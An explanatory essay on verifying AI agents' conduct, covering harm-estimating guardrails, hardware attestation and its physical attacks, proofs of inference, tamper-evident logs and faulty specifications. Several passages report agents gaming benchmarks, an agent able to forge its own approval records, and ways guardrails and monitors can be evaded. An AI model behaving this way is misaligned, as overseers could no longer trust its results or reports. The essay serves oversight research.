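The critics also argue that a probability is of little use for the worst threats. Knowing that a DNA synthesiser has only a 1% chance of making a dangerous pathogen doesn't help much, they say, because people will deliberately misuse it. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance, someone who made 100 attempts would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The critics suspect that a 50% guarantee would require nearly as much modelling as one close to 100%.

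This argument is strong when one failure would be catastrophic and an attacker can keep trying. It is weaker for running a warehouse, where a company might accept a proven 1% chance of running out of stock.

### A separate estimator of harm

If nobody can write down one reliable world model, a verifier can weigh several. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) propose a separate system that estimates the probability of harm before each action, so that a guardrail can reject the action if the estimate exceeds a threshold. They compare this system to a committee whose members hold different theories, one of which is correct. Averaging the members' estimates could hide a warning from the member who is right. Using the highest estimate would be safe, but one member with an implausible theory could then block every action.

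Their solution takes plausibility into account. For each theory, the system multiplies the theory's probability given the data by the probability of harm that the theory predicts. It selects the theory with the largest product and uses that theory's harm estimate as the bound. Here is how this might work for a request to add water to the tank:

| Theory | Probability given the data | Predicted probability of overflow | Product |
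|---|---|---|---|
| A: rain stays moderate | 0.90 | 0.001 | 0.0009 |
| B: a storm is coming | 0.09 | 0.5 | 0.045 |
| C: the drain has failed | 0.01 | 0.9 | 0.009 |

The products sum to an average estimate of about 5.5%. Theory B is the cautious theory, so the bound is 50%, and a guardrail with a 10% threshold would refuse the request.

Once there is enough data, the true theory is the most probable one. The selected theory is therefore no more probable than the true theory, but its probability multiplied by its harm estimate is at least as large. Its harm estimate must then be an upper bound on the true probability of harm.

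If C is true but still has a probability of only 1%, the bound of 50% is too low. The theorem guarantees that the bound will stop being too low once there is enough independent data, provided the true theory is among the candidates. An operator can't tell from the theorem whether that point has arrived. Bengio and colleagues also derive bounds for data that are not independent, but leave open how to collect good data about harm.

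An estimator trained on human text might also develop goals of its own and distort its estimates. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) address this with two main measures. They label most training text as somebody's claim, so that the predictor treats it as evidence to explain, not as a fact or a goal to adopt. They also never reward the predictor for what happens after someone uses its predictions. A guardrail compares the estimated odds of harm if the system acts with the odds if it abstains. If acting raises the log-odds of harm by more than a threshold, the system withholds its output and can hand over to a safe fallback.

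This test limits how much an action multiplies the risk. Raising the probability of an overflow from 1% to 2% roughly doubles the odds, and so does raising it from 0.001% to 0.002%.

Bengio and colleagues prove that, under assumptions about training and about how rare dangerous predictors are, training is unlikely to produce one. Intuitively, a dangerous predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions, and nothing in training rewards this. The theorem does not cover honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. For example, an honest predictor could still miss a storm if the tank's records contained none. Bengio and colleagues have also not yet supplied a complete method for labelling the text, only a list of requirements for one.

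An agent that sees the risk estimate may also misread it. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) describes an agent handling an appeal over a removed video that consulted a risk predictor before filing a dispute. The predictor returned a risk score of zero. The agent took this as confirmation that the procedural conditions were met and went ahead with its original plan. One case doesn't show how common this error is, but it is a good reason to send the score to a gate that can only block actions, and to check conditions such as approvals separately.

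### How ARIA's programme changed

The critics' simplest complaint is that nobody has demonstrated a gatekeeper on a serious problem. The largest attempt was Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme run by the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). In the original plan, Dalrymple hoped to show that AI with quantitative guarantees could outperform existing methods in at least one area, such as balancing an electricity grid. The demonstration was meant to help build a worldwide consensus that frontier AI should be used only inside systems with such guarantees.

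The plan changed in late 2025. Dalrymple explains in *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that ARIA stopped selecting a team to develop specialised machine learning because general AI models were likely to acquire many of the necessary skills anyway. Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, reports in the revised thesis of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, that £18 million set aside for that work went to tools for mathematical modelling and proof. Ammann also thinks timely international agreement on gatekeepers is less likely than before. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity.

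ARIA also cancelled a planned second phase of projects on physical systems. The programme's web page, *Safeguarded AI*, cites as a reason that events had disproved the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. This is a serious problem for the original strategy, because a gatekeeper restrains only the systems that someone has put behind it, while stronger defences also help against systems without a gatekeeper.

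Eight cybersecurity projects now share £22 million. Their targets include software that contains AI agents and code that runs on millions of Android devices. Cybersecurity has a good precedent in HACMS, an American military research programme that Ammann cites. Its formally verified components, including some on a helicopter, withstood sustained attacks by professional testers. Such methods had not spread to larger systems because writing proofs took too much effort, which Ammann expects AI to reduce. AI searches for the proofs and the checker stays small, as in Necula's scheme. People then have to focus on auditing the specifications and assumptions.

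ARIA attributes these changes to the pace of AI progress and to politics, not to a failed attempt to model the physical world, so they are weak evidence for the critics' view that such models are out of reach. But the programme has moved to software, where the critics already agreed that proofs work, and a large test of a gatekeeper on a physical system will have to wait. Ammann still lists energy, transport and medical devices as later targets, though the programme is due to end in late 2027.

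## How can an outsider know which checks were run?

The company's bank accepts payment orders from the office agent only if the approval check has run. But the bank can't access the company's server, and the company has an interest in claiming that it ran the check even if it didn't. If the bank had an authentic trace, it could run the short automaton for R2 itself and would need no attestation. Usually, though, the company wants to keep its mail and invoices private, and the bank can't tell whether the company invented the trace. The bank therefore needs evidence for a program claim, namely that a particular version of the monitor handled this order.

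### Remote attestation, step by step

A trusted execution environment is a part of a computer that the hardware isolates from everything else on the machine, including the operating system. It can sign a statement of which program it is running. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, use one to show users that an agent's response passed through a known guardrail. Applied to the office, their procedure goes like this:

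1. **Hash the program.** The company publishes the monitor's code. Anyone can then compute its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if a single byte of the program changes. This rules out quiet edits, because release 7, with its bug, has a different hash from the corrected release.
2. **Load it.** The hardware loads the monitor into the isolated area and records the hash itself. The company therefore can't run release 7 and report the hash of another release, and its administrators can't alter the program once it is running. The company adds its agent only after this step, as a secret input, so its prompts stay private.
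3. **Bind the input and output.** When the agent issues a payment order, the monitor hashes the input and the order together and passes the result to the hardware. This stops the company from attaching a genuine statement to a different order.
4. **Sign.** The hardware signs both hashes with a key that should never leave it, and the maker certifies that key. Nobody can then produce the statement on an ordinary computer.
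5. **Check.** The bank checks the signature against the maker's published key, compares the program's hash with the one it computed from the public code, and recomputes the hash of the input and order. If it skipped the second comparison, it would know only that some program had run on genuine hardware.

These steps don't stop the company from sending the same order and valid statement twice. To prevent that, each input has to contain something new, such as a random number the bank chooses. Jin and colleagues also built a version that leaves the input out of the hash. Its statement shows that an answer passed through the guardrail, but not which question the agent was answering.

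### A guardrail that ran and a response that is safe

Jin and colleagues tested the method on OpenClaw, an open-source agent, with GPT-5.1 as its language model and Amazon's Nitro Enclaves as the trusted execution environment. A small server inside the enclave is the agent's only route to a language model, and it applies the guardrail to inputs, tool calls and responses. The guardrails tested included Llama Guard 3, a content filter, and Loki, which searches the web to check factual claims.

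They then tampered with the system by changing a line of the guardrail's code in ten trials, a random byte of the signed statement in 100, and the response in another 100. The user's check failed every time. Hashes and signatures are designed to detect such changes, so the test mainly shows that the software makes the comparisons correctly.

Running the guardrail in the enclave added 34% to the delay on average. Signing took another tenth of a second, and the user's check took five milliseconds. The machine cost 19.2 cents an hour instead of 1.04 cents, about 18 times as much, because the enclave has to hold a whole Linux system and all the guardrail's software in memory. About $140 a month is a lot for a hobbyist's chatbot but very little for a company's payment system.

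The content filter caught 54% of the unsafe items in its test set. If an agent produced 100 unsafe responses of that kind, about 46 would reach users, each with a valid and accurate attestation that the guardrail had run.

A dishonest developer could get even more past the filter. The guardrail must be public for users to compare hashes, so the developer can study it and search for wording that it misses. Jin and colleagues give the example of a financial news agent that presents a valid proof along with false advice. They conclude that nobody should advertise the method as proof of safety and recommend that users insist on guardrails that the research community has tested well.

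The attestation also does not cover Llama Guard itself, which did not run in the enclave. The program in the enclave sent each text to an outside service and acted on the reply. The signed hash shows which service the program contacted, but users have to trust that the service ran Llama Guard. The hash does not cover the developer's agent either. If the agent can run commands inside the enclave, it might switch off the guardrail after the hardware has recorded the hash. Jin and colleagues suggest letting developers add only prompts, not code.

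In their demonstration on the messaging service Telegram, users had to ask for an attestation. A developer could run both guarded and unguarded copies of the agent and answer from whichever was convenient, so attestation protects only a recipient who rejects anything that arrives without it. The bank can easily do this, but a person chatting with a bot probably won't.

### What the hardware's signature depends on

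A signature from the hardware is only as trustworthy as the maker's control of its keys. According to *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on the technology in AMD's server processors, users have to trust that nobody built a backdoor into the chip, that AMD keeps its root keys secret, that the firmware of the chip's security processor has no exploitable flaw, and that AMD's key service provides authentic certificates.

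Whether an outsider must trust the cloud operator depends on the product. AMD's design treats the operator's software as untrusted. Amazon both makes and operates Nitro Enclaves, and Jin and colleagues trust it to measure the program correctly and to protect the signing key. Amazon's signature therefore gives no added assurance to a bank that would not take Amazon's word for what ran.

The other major assumption is that attackers have no physical access to the server, and this became much harder to defend in 2025. Researchers published two attacks that year, Battering RAM and TEE.fail, which extract secrets from a server through a device attached to its memory. The Hacker News (2025) reported that the equipment for TEE.fail cost under $1,000 and that the attack in some cases extracted attestation keys from fully updated machines.

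Someone with such a key can sign any pair of hashes on any computer. The bank's check would still succeed even if none of the earlier steps had happened. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, the researchers demonstrated this by forging an Intel statement with nonsensical program hashes that passed at Intel's highest trust level. They also used stolen keys to pass Nvidia's attestation while running AI workloads without any protection.

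Intel and AMD both consider such attacks outside the protection their products are meant to provide, and SC Media reported that neither planned a fix. *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains that a fix would require changing the processor's encryption hardware. It adds that machines in closely guarded data centres are better protected, because the attacker has to install the device on the machine itself.

The location of the office's server therefore matters. If it is in the company's own basement, the company has both a motive to cheat and physical access to the server, so the bank should not put much weight on the signature. Moving the server to a large cloud provider helps, but the bank then has to trust the provider's guards and staff, which AMD's design was meant to make unnecessary.

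Guards don't protect against an attack that needs only software. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes one that extracts a root secret behind the attestation keys of one generation of AMD server chips. A careful bank would stop accepting signatures from those chips.

### Proving the computation itself

A cryptographic proof of computation doesn't depend on the hardware. The provider publishes a commitment to a model's weights, which fixes them without necessarily revealing them. For each response, the provider then proves that this model, given this prompt, produced this output. If the proof reveals nothing else, it is a zero-knowledge proof.

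In simplified form, the provider writes every step of the model's calculation as an equation whose error should be zero. It commits to all the intermediate values, so it can't adjust them later. The checker then picks a random number r and tests whether

e₁r + e₂r² + … + eₙrⁿ = 0,

where e₁ to eₙ are the errors. If even one error isn't zero, this polynomial has at most n roots, so a random r from a large enough range will almost certainly expose it. Further steps let the checker confirm the sum without computing every term.

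Until recently, this was far too slow for large models. In *VET Your Agent*, Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues (2025) considered it practical only for "tiny" models. An earlier system, zkLLM, took 388 seconds to prove one run of a model with 7 billion parameters, according to measurements in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026).

Two systems from November 2026 are much faster. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) proved a 4,096-token run of a model with 32 billion parameters in 92.5 seconds on one graphics processor, for 6.4 cents. Proving took 41 to 50 times as long as the computation. The proofs are also large, at 135 megabytes for that run. They are not zero-knowledge, so Solberg intends them for auditors of models whose weights are public.

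The other system is Anthropic's FlashProve. Anthropic built it because users can't currently tell whether a response came from the model they asked for or from a cheaper substitute, according to the company's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026). FlashProve hides the weights and handles a model that uses about 16 billion of its 400 billion parameters for each token. Solberg reports that each proof is about 19 megabytes but by default checks only one output token. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) reports that proving takes 71 to 93 times as long as an ordinary deployment takes to process the prompt.

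Both systems produce proofs about a version of the model that uses only whole numbers. The usual floating-point arithmetic gives slightly different results depending on the hardware and how the provider groups requests, so there is no single correct answer. Solberg's whole-number version of the 32-billion-parameter model chose the same next token as the original in 86.3% of positions. A provider that serves the original therefore can't use such a proof for its actual responses.

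Song tries to avoid this by checking the original arithmetic to within a rounding tolerance, on a random sample of the work. The resulting claim is weaker, because with the default settings a provider could replace just under half of the generated tokens in every response and still pass. Lowering that threshold to a tenth of the tokens would require 2,073 samples instead of 315 and about 6.6 times as much computation per proof.

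A proof about the language model is of limited use to the office, because R2 has to hold whatever the model does. Such a proof would be more useful if the monitor were a language model, since the bank would then know that nobody had swapped the monitor for a more lenient one. A proof about a small program such as the R2 automaton should take far less computation than one about a language model. It could convince the bank that the automaton accepted a trace without revealing the trace, though the bank would still need a reason to believe the trace was authentic.

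### Running the computation again

Several parties can also run the same computation and compare results. If most of them are honest, the majority result is correct. Other schemes use less computation by accepting the first result and repeating the work only if someone disputes it, which requires at least one honest party to be monitoring the results.

Language models are awkward to check this way. A rounding difference can change one token, and every later token may then differ, so two honest parties can get different outputs. The parties also need the weights, which most commercial providers keep secret.

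An agent's actions are even harder to repeat. Three auditors can't each pay invoice 114 to find out whether the bank confirms it. They can replay the agent's decisions using recorded replies, but then they depend on that record.

### Signed transcripts of web sessions

Grigor and colleagues address whether those replies are authentic. Most agents consist of a small program that calls a language model and other services over the web, and whoever runs that program can alter what comes back. An ordinary encrypted connection proves where a reply came from only to the two parties using it. The company knows that a reply came from the bank, but it can't prove this to an auditor, since it holds the same session keys as the bank and could have written the reply itself.

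A web proof adds a third party, called a notary, to the company's connection with the bank, and the bank doesn't have to change anything. The company and the notary jointly hold the company's side of the connection, so neither can complete the session alone, but only the company can read the messages. At the end, the notary signs a commitment to the encrypted conversation. The company can then show an auditor selected parts, such as the line that confirms the payment, and keep its passwords hidden.

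The auditor has to trust the notary, because a company that secretly controlled it could forge any conversation. Several organisations can share the notary's role to reduce this risk, or the notary can run in a trusted execution environment, which made sessions about 12% slower in the tests.

Notarising a message takes longer as the conversation grows, because the agent resends the whole history with each request. For five commercial models, the first notarised message took 16% to 77% longer than a direct call, and the 32nd took about two to eight times as long. Grigor and colleagues also built a trading agent, which took 5.8 seconds to reach an authenticated decision, which is fast enough for an agent that trades occasionally.

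A web proof shows what a server sent, but not whether the content was true. If the language model's provider substitutes a cheaper model, the transcript records the cheaper model's answer. The company can also delay or suppress results, or run the agent twenty times and present only the transcript it likes, which would still be genuine.

| Method | What it shows | What it relies on | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
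| Hardware attestation | A known program produced this output | The maker, its keys and firmware, and no physical attack | 25–38% longer (Jin and colleagues) |
| Proof of computation | A committed model computed this output | Cryptography | 41–50 times the computation (Solberg) |
| Repeated execution | Most parties got the same output | An honest majority and repeatable results | One full run per party |
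| Web proof | A named server sent this reply | The notary and the server | 16–77% longer at first, 2–8 times as long by message 32 (Grigor and colleagues) |

A system can combine these methods. The trading agent used web proofs for its language model, where secrecy mattered, and a cheaper relay inside a trusted execution environment for public market prices. The Centre for Cryptographic Trust Infrastructure (CCTI), which announced its launch in November 2026 with a £2.4 million grant from ARIA, wants to extend such combinations to claims about the physical world. It hopes to let a supplier's agent prove facts about the supplier's production or finances to a buyer's agent without revealing the records.

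### Logs that show tampering

An auditor who arrives in December needs evidence about the whole year. The standard tool is a hash-chained log, in which each entry includes the hash of the entry before it. If the company deletes the fourth entry of the morning's trace, where the agent opened the salary file, the hash in the fifth entry no longer matches the entry before it, and the auditor can tell that something is missing.

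The company could instead recompute the fifth entry and everything after it, leaving no visible break in the chain. The chain therefore protects against rewriting only if someone else holds a recent hash, or if the company doesn't control the key that signs the entries. If the company sent its latest hash to the auditor every evening, it could rewrite at most one day's entries without detection.

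An auditor may want to check a single entry in a long log without reading the rest. *Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) records agents' actions in a Merkle tree, which hashes entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and so on until a single root hash remains. Proving that one entry belongs to a log of 10,000 takes 14 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 448 bytes. A similar short proof shows that today's log extends yesterday's without changing it.

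Zhang's system protects the log from the agent, but not from someone with full control of the machine, who can stop the recorder and rebuild the tree. Zhang designed it for people who run agents on their own computers and so have this control. These owners can use the log to see what their agents did, but it gives outsiders only weak evidence of what the owners did. Zhang proposed running the recorder in a trusted execution environment and publishing the roots elsewhere, but had implemented neither.

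### Actions that nobody recorded

Rhodes and Kang (2026), in *Proof of Execution*, combine a hash-chained log with a check of the rules. In their design, a gateway permits or refuses each action, a separate component carries out permitted actions, and a recorder signs the log. A validator then issues a certificate if the log is well formed and meets five conditions:

- A valid and unrevoked authorisation covers the whole run.
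- Each action with an outside effect has its own permission from the gateway.
- No effect follows from a refused request.
- All the hashes and signatures match.
- The recorded inputs match those the system declared, so that others can replay the run.

In a small prototype, this added about 2.7 milliseconds per run. Rhodes and Kang tested the validator on logs in which they had altered, reordered or deleted entries, or inserted an action without a permission. It rejected every such log, over 10,000 trials for each kind of attack. They acknowledge that this shows the mechanism works, not that a real deployment would be secure, because the checks reject such logs by construction.

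All five conditions concern only what is in the log. Suppose an employee who knows the bank password, or a forgotten script, pays invoice 115 through the bank's website. The log has no entry for the payment, so every hash still matches and every recorded action still has a permission. The validator issues its certificate even though the company has made an unapproved payment.

Rhodes and Kang therefore have to assume "trace completeness", meaning that the recorder seals an entry for every effect before the effect occurs. Their theorem makes the cost of this assumption explicit. If signatures and hashes are secure, the probability of a valid certificate for a run that broke the rules is at most about

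ε_tc + ε_dep + ε_clock.

Here ε_tc is the probability that an effect goes unrecorded, ε_dep that the run used an undeclared input, and ε_clock that the recorder's clock ran backwards. Stronger cryptography reduces none of these. If one effect in a hundred went unrecorded, the theorem's bound on the failure rate would be at least 1%.

The remedy is to make the unofficial routes useless, which also supports complete mediation. Rhodes and Kang prove that the log is complete if only one component holds the credentials for outside effects, that component waits for the recorder's signed receipt before acting, and nobody has stolen the recorder's key. The first condition fails if, for example, an employee also has the bank password.

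A log that is complete in this sense has an entry for every payment, but it may also have entries for payments that never happened. The recorder seals each entry before the payment, and a crash can occur in between. An auditor who wants to know what the company actually paid therefore needs evidence from outside the log.

Comparing the log with the bank's own statement reveals both omissions, where a payment has no matching log entry, and failures, where a log entry has no matching payment. The company could use a web proof to show the statement to an auditor who has no access to the account. The comparison works for payments because the bank has its own reasons to keep a full list of them. If the agent reads the salary file by an unrecorded route, there may be no second list to compare with the log.

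## What if the specification is wrong?

A complete log, a genuine signature and a valid proof can all support the claim that the agent obeyed the rule. But if the company wrote the wrong rule, they don't protect the company or reveal the mistake.

For example, Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, write policies for agents in Datalog, a logic language for querying databases. One of their rules has almost the same form as R2:

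`Deny(a) :- ProtectedAPICall(a), not HasApproval(a).`

This rule blocks any action that calls a protected service without an approval on record. The monitor looks up HasApproval among facts that other software supplies, and doesn't check whether the manager approved the action.

Suppose the manager gives approvals by chat, and the company lets the agent copy them into the approvals table. The agent can then write "115 approved" into the table and pay invoice 115, whether or not the manager approved it. Any payment can satisfy the rule this way. The monitor is working correctly, and a containment proof would still hold, because the proof covers whatever the agent records.

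The obvious remedy is to let only the software behind the manager's approval button write to the table, as with consent in C-Trace. The rule is then as reliable as the records in the table. Yin (2026) reports in *Grading the Graders* that a gate of this kind stopped every unauthorised call in a test, but that 8.8% of attacks succeeded when 10% of the records were forged.

### Four faults

A proof can succeed despite any of these faults in the specification:

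- **A rule is missing.** R2 covers payments, but nobody wrote a rule about changing a supplier's bank details. The agent changes them, and an approved payment goes to a thief.
- **A rule is always true.** The company requires an approval for every entry in its table of card payments, but the office pays only by bank transfer. The table is always empty, so nothing can break the rule.
- **A rule restates the program.** Someone writes R2 by reading the code of release 7, which counts a request for approval as an approval. The rule then has the same bug, and the proof confirms that the program matches it.
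- **A rule's terms don't match the real system.** In R2, "approval" means the manager's decision, but in the table it means whatever the agent wrote. Similarly, if the company adopts a new payment service and nobody lists it as protected, the Datalog rule never blocks its payments.

Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) explain in *Reality Is the Final Verifier* that proofs don't detect such faults because a proof assumes that the requirements and the model of the program's surroundings are correct.

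### A database that stopped storing data

In *The Time is Here for Just-in-Time Systems*, Liu, Krentsel and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write key-value stores, simple databases that save a value under a key and return it on request. After about 12 rounds without progress, one store suddenly became about six times faster. A human reviewer, surprised by the gain, read the code. The agent had noticed that the benchmark calculated each value from its key and a small seed, so its store kept only a 16-byte seed for each key and recalculated the value at every read. The store passed its tests because all its answers were correct, but it could not have held real data.

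One of the paper's example specifications has 250 million values of 100 bytes each. Keeping seeds instead of the values would reduce the memory needed from 25 GB to 4 GB, which fits within the 8 GB that the specification allows.

Krentsel and colleagues attribute the failure to predictable test data and to the lack of a rule that the store must keep arbitrary values. The test data probably mattered more, because the example specification already requires a read to return the last value written. No one could have proved that the agent's store does this for every possible value, since a 16-byte seed can't represent every 100-byte value. But a proof that assumed the benchmark's values would have succeeded, much as the proof about the water tank relied on a limit on rainfall.

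Formal verification doesn't prevent this kind of shortcut in anything the proof doesn't cover. GenDB-V is an AI-generated database whose developers describe it as formally verified and report speedups of 22 to 61 times over established systems. According to Database Architects' *Next-Level Benchmarking Overfitting* (2026), the largest gains came from preparing data in advance for each benchmark query. In another mode, the agents had hard-coded facts about the benchmark's data generator, such as customer k always being in row k − 1. The code checks these facts, so its answers may well be correct, but a proof of correct answers doesn't show that the speedups will carry over to a real company's data.

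### An empty rule that passed three tests

Moon and Varshney took precautions against bad specifications in their PocketFlow test, but one rule still turned out to be empty. They worried that a language model with access to the program would write rules that merely described it. So in their main setup, the model that wrote the safety rule couldn't see the program. It worked from a template and a description of the interface, and later steps could not weaken its rule. For comparison, they ran a version in which the model could see the program.

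Every specification then had to pass three automatic tests:

- Dafny, the proof tool, must be able to parse and type-check it within 30 seconds.
- Dafny must reject the proof once its main assumptions and arguments have been stripped out. If the stripped version passes, the specification demands nothing.
- Dafny must reject the proof after a language model plants a plausible mistake in it.

The template listed the agent's tool calls and required each to be on an approved list. This did not suit one of the two agents, whose sensitive action was reading documents. The rule-writer that couldn't see the program treated each document as a tool call, so its rule did restrict which documents the agent could read, though under a misleading name. The rule-writer that could see the program recognised that documents weren't tool calls and left the list of tool calls empty. An empty list contains no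 unapproved calls, so the agent could read any document without breaking the rule.

Both specifications passed all three tests. The tests damaged only the proof file, which links the program to the abstract model, and confirmed that Dafny detected the damage. They did not check whether the list in the safety rule ever contained anything. Moon and Varshney propose adding a check that each safety rule applies to something in at least one reachable state. That would catch an empty rule, but a single permitted tool call would satisfy the check, so a weak rule could still pass.

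The experiment is only weak evidence for hiding the program from the rule-writer. It had four runs. Hiding the program was meant to prevent rules that merely restate it, but even the rule-writer with access never produced such a rule. The interface description also came from models that had explored the code, so a mistake in it could still reach the rule.

### Ways to test a rule

A more direct test is to break the program on purpose. For R2, someone removes the approval check from the payment program and runs the proof again. If the proof still succeeds, the rule is too weak. This test would probably have exposed the empty PocketFlow rule, because a program that let the agent read forbidden documents would still have satisfied it.

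The test covers only the faults that someone thinks of planting. A rule that restates the program also scores better than it should, because almost any change to the program breaks it. The company can detect this by trying the rule on a different program known to be correct. A rule copied exactly from release 7 would reject the corrected release too.

Another method is to search for traces that satisfy the rule and show them to the people who wanted the rule. Krentsel and colleagues point out that people can often judge a concrete case more easily than state a general rule. In their example, a company doesn't realise that refunds need human approval until an agent has processed its first four-figure refund. A search on R2 might produce the trace "agent records approval of 115, agent pays 115", and the manager would see the problem at once. But if the model has only an event called "115 approved"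 and doesn't record who caused it, the same trace looks harmless.

Freezing a rule before anyone writes the program stops an agent from weakening a rule it can't satisfy, but it also freezes any mistakes in the rule. Liu and colleagues asked for a store with an "8 GB memory budget". The agent's store used all 8 GB while idle and ran out of memory within 30 seconds of the evaluation. The researchers then added a requirement for spare memory, which had seemed too obvious to write down. It is therefore better to stop only the agent from changing the rules, so that people can still correct them. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) proposes that a person approve the specification, and that the agent building the software never see the tests, so that it can't tailor its work to them.

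Human approval is only useful if the person understands the rule. *'Trust but verify'; or, 'the correctness ratchet'* (2026), a post on the programming blog baby steps, predicts that programmers will have agents write complicated formulas. It also cites a requirement that hardly anyone could formalise, to display a warning "in a prominent fashion". The post suggests having the agent record its reasons and evidence. Software can confirm that the evidence is accurate, but not that the reasoning is sound.

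### Translating written policies

Most company policies are written in ordinary language, so someone has to translate them before a monitor can enforce them. Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026), in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, had language models translate an 88-rule policy for a medical-records agent into Cedar, the policy language that OpenShell adopted. Other researchers had coded only 23 of the rules by hand. A program checked the translation for empty and contradictory rules, and a language model judged whether it kept the original meaning.

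Mondl and colleagues then measured how often the rules blocked recorded runs of the agent. On ordinary tasks, the rules blocked 253 of the 259 runs in which the agent tried to change a record. The two rules that fired most often require the agent to restate the patient's details and get confirmation before a change. If the recorded runs lacked those steps, the blocks were correct. But the block rate doesn't measure errors in the translation, because a mistranslation that banned all changes would have blocked all 259 runs.

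A translation can also lose part of a rule's meaning. *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026) evaluates a system in which duties stated with "must" take effect only as permissions. R3 would become a permission to pay approved invoices, and an agent that never paid any would comply. Repeated runs differed on at most two of 234 sentences, but a translator can make the same mistake every time. The study's error counts also depend on a single round of marking and on the marking guide's distinction between minor problems and errors.

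Clearer error rates are available for mathematics and software. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, cite several:

- An AI agent translated graduate-level mathematics into Lean. Lean could process 89.5% of the statements, but only 60.5% were faithful to the original, so about a third of those that Lean could process had a different meaning.
- Frontier models wrote specifications of existing software. Nearly all had correct syntax, but they scored only about 46% on agreement with the actual code.
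- Language models that judged AI-written specifications for Rust programs missed a quarter of the faulty ones.

These figures are only a rough guide to office policies, which usually involve simpler logic but vaguer words.

Some of the errors are hard to notice. In one case, a translator was given the false step "3ˣ = 5, so 3ˣ⁺² = 51" (the correct answer is 45) and added the condition that x is a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the statement applies to nothing, and Lean can prove it. The rule about an empty table of card payments has the same fault.

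### Who declares the condition?

*Grading the Graders* ranks verifiers by the source of the condition they check. The ranking runs from conditions declared by the language model under test, at the bottom, through rules taken from the text of the problem and independent evidence such as a measurement, to properties that an algorithm can settle completely. Yin calls it "trust recursion" when a verifier faithfully checks a condition that the tested model chose.

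Yin built a system in which a language model split mathematics problems into steps and an exact checker verified the steps. The checker passed all 42 of its tests. But the whole system solved 13 to 16 of 20 problems, depending on the run, while the language model alone solved all 20. The results depended mostly on how the model split up the problems, and a reliable checker couldn't make up for a bad split.

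The agent may also leave something out. In one problem, the correct answers were 0 and 2, but the model proposed only 2. The checker confirmed that 2 was a solution but could not detect that 0 was missing. Similarly, a log validator cannot detect a payment that was never recorded.

Yin also distinguishes evidence that someone authorised an action, evidence that a claim is true, and evidence that an action took place. The manager's click is evidence only of authorisation, so an attestation based on it should not imply that the supplier received the money.

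The ranking is one researcher's proposal, and applying it takes judgement. When language models classified verifiers by the same written procedure, their agreement with Yin was moderate (0.43 to 0.55 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). No independent human raters have tried the procedure. Even so, asking who declared the condition is a good way to find the fault in the self-approving agent. The same question applies to proofs, since Lean can check every step of a proof without checking whether a language model stated the right theorem.

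### Are specifications now the bottleneck?

Tolmach and Klaus argue that as AI makes proofs easier to produce, choosing the specification, the model and the assumptions becomes the difficult part. They also warn that an agent rewarded for finishing a proof has an incentive to weaken the statement instead of finding the bug. Their employer, Runtime Verification, sells formal verification, so it benefits if customers believe that AI can't do this work without experts, but the error rates they cite come from other researchers. Lorica (2026) reports in *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards* that Leo de Moura, who created Lean and also has a stake in the field, expects a similar shift towards writing and reviewing specifications.

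Whether they are right depends on what is being specified. Lorica describes lean-zip, a compression program whose central requirement is that compressing and then decompressing a file returns the original. The specification is hardly a bottleneck here, because this requirement is short and unlikely to change. AI agents could rewrite the program repeatedly for speed, with Lean checking the same property each time. Krentsel and colleagues go further for a circuit that adds two 8-bit numbers. They accept that its specification can be complete if the only requirement is the right sum for each of the 65,536 possible pairs of inputs.

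R2 is as short as either of these requirements, but its meaning depends on how the office works. Someone has to find out which button, table and bank message correspond to "approval" and "payment", and who can change them. They have to repeat this whenever the company changes its payment software, even if an AI system can redo the proof in minutes.

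## How much protection does a fallible verifier give?

Even when the specification is right, the verifier may be faulty. Suppose the office agent mishandles 1% of payment requests, and the verifier, tested separately, misjudges 5% of them. A bad payment would get through on 1% × 5% = 0.05% of requests if the two failed independently, but there is seldom a good reason to think that they do.

### Programs written separately can fail together

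The best-known test of independence concerns N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program and the system uses the output that most of the versions agree on. The idea dates from the 1970s, and Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people are trying it again now that language models have made extra versions cheap.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) describes an experiment with 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Students at two American universities wrote the versions from a single specification, without discussing the work with each other. Each version had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on the same million random inputs and compared the results with those of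 a "gold" program that had already been through several million tests.

Six versions never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, compared with about 126 expected if they had failed independently at the same rates. On two inputs, eight versions failed at once.

Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because of rounding. More than one programmer forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees, as well as when it is zero. Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification for any of these mistakes.

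The programs were short and most of the programmers had little work experience, so the factor of ten may not apply to other software. A majority vote among several versions can still correct many mistakes, but the experiment shows that having different people write the versions is not enough to make their failures independent.

### Hard cases are hard for both

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already explained how this can happen. For each input x, let θ(x) be the proportion of programmers whose program would fail on it. Two programs chosen at random both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs, this gives

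P(both fail) = (average of θ)² + variance of θ.

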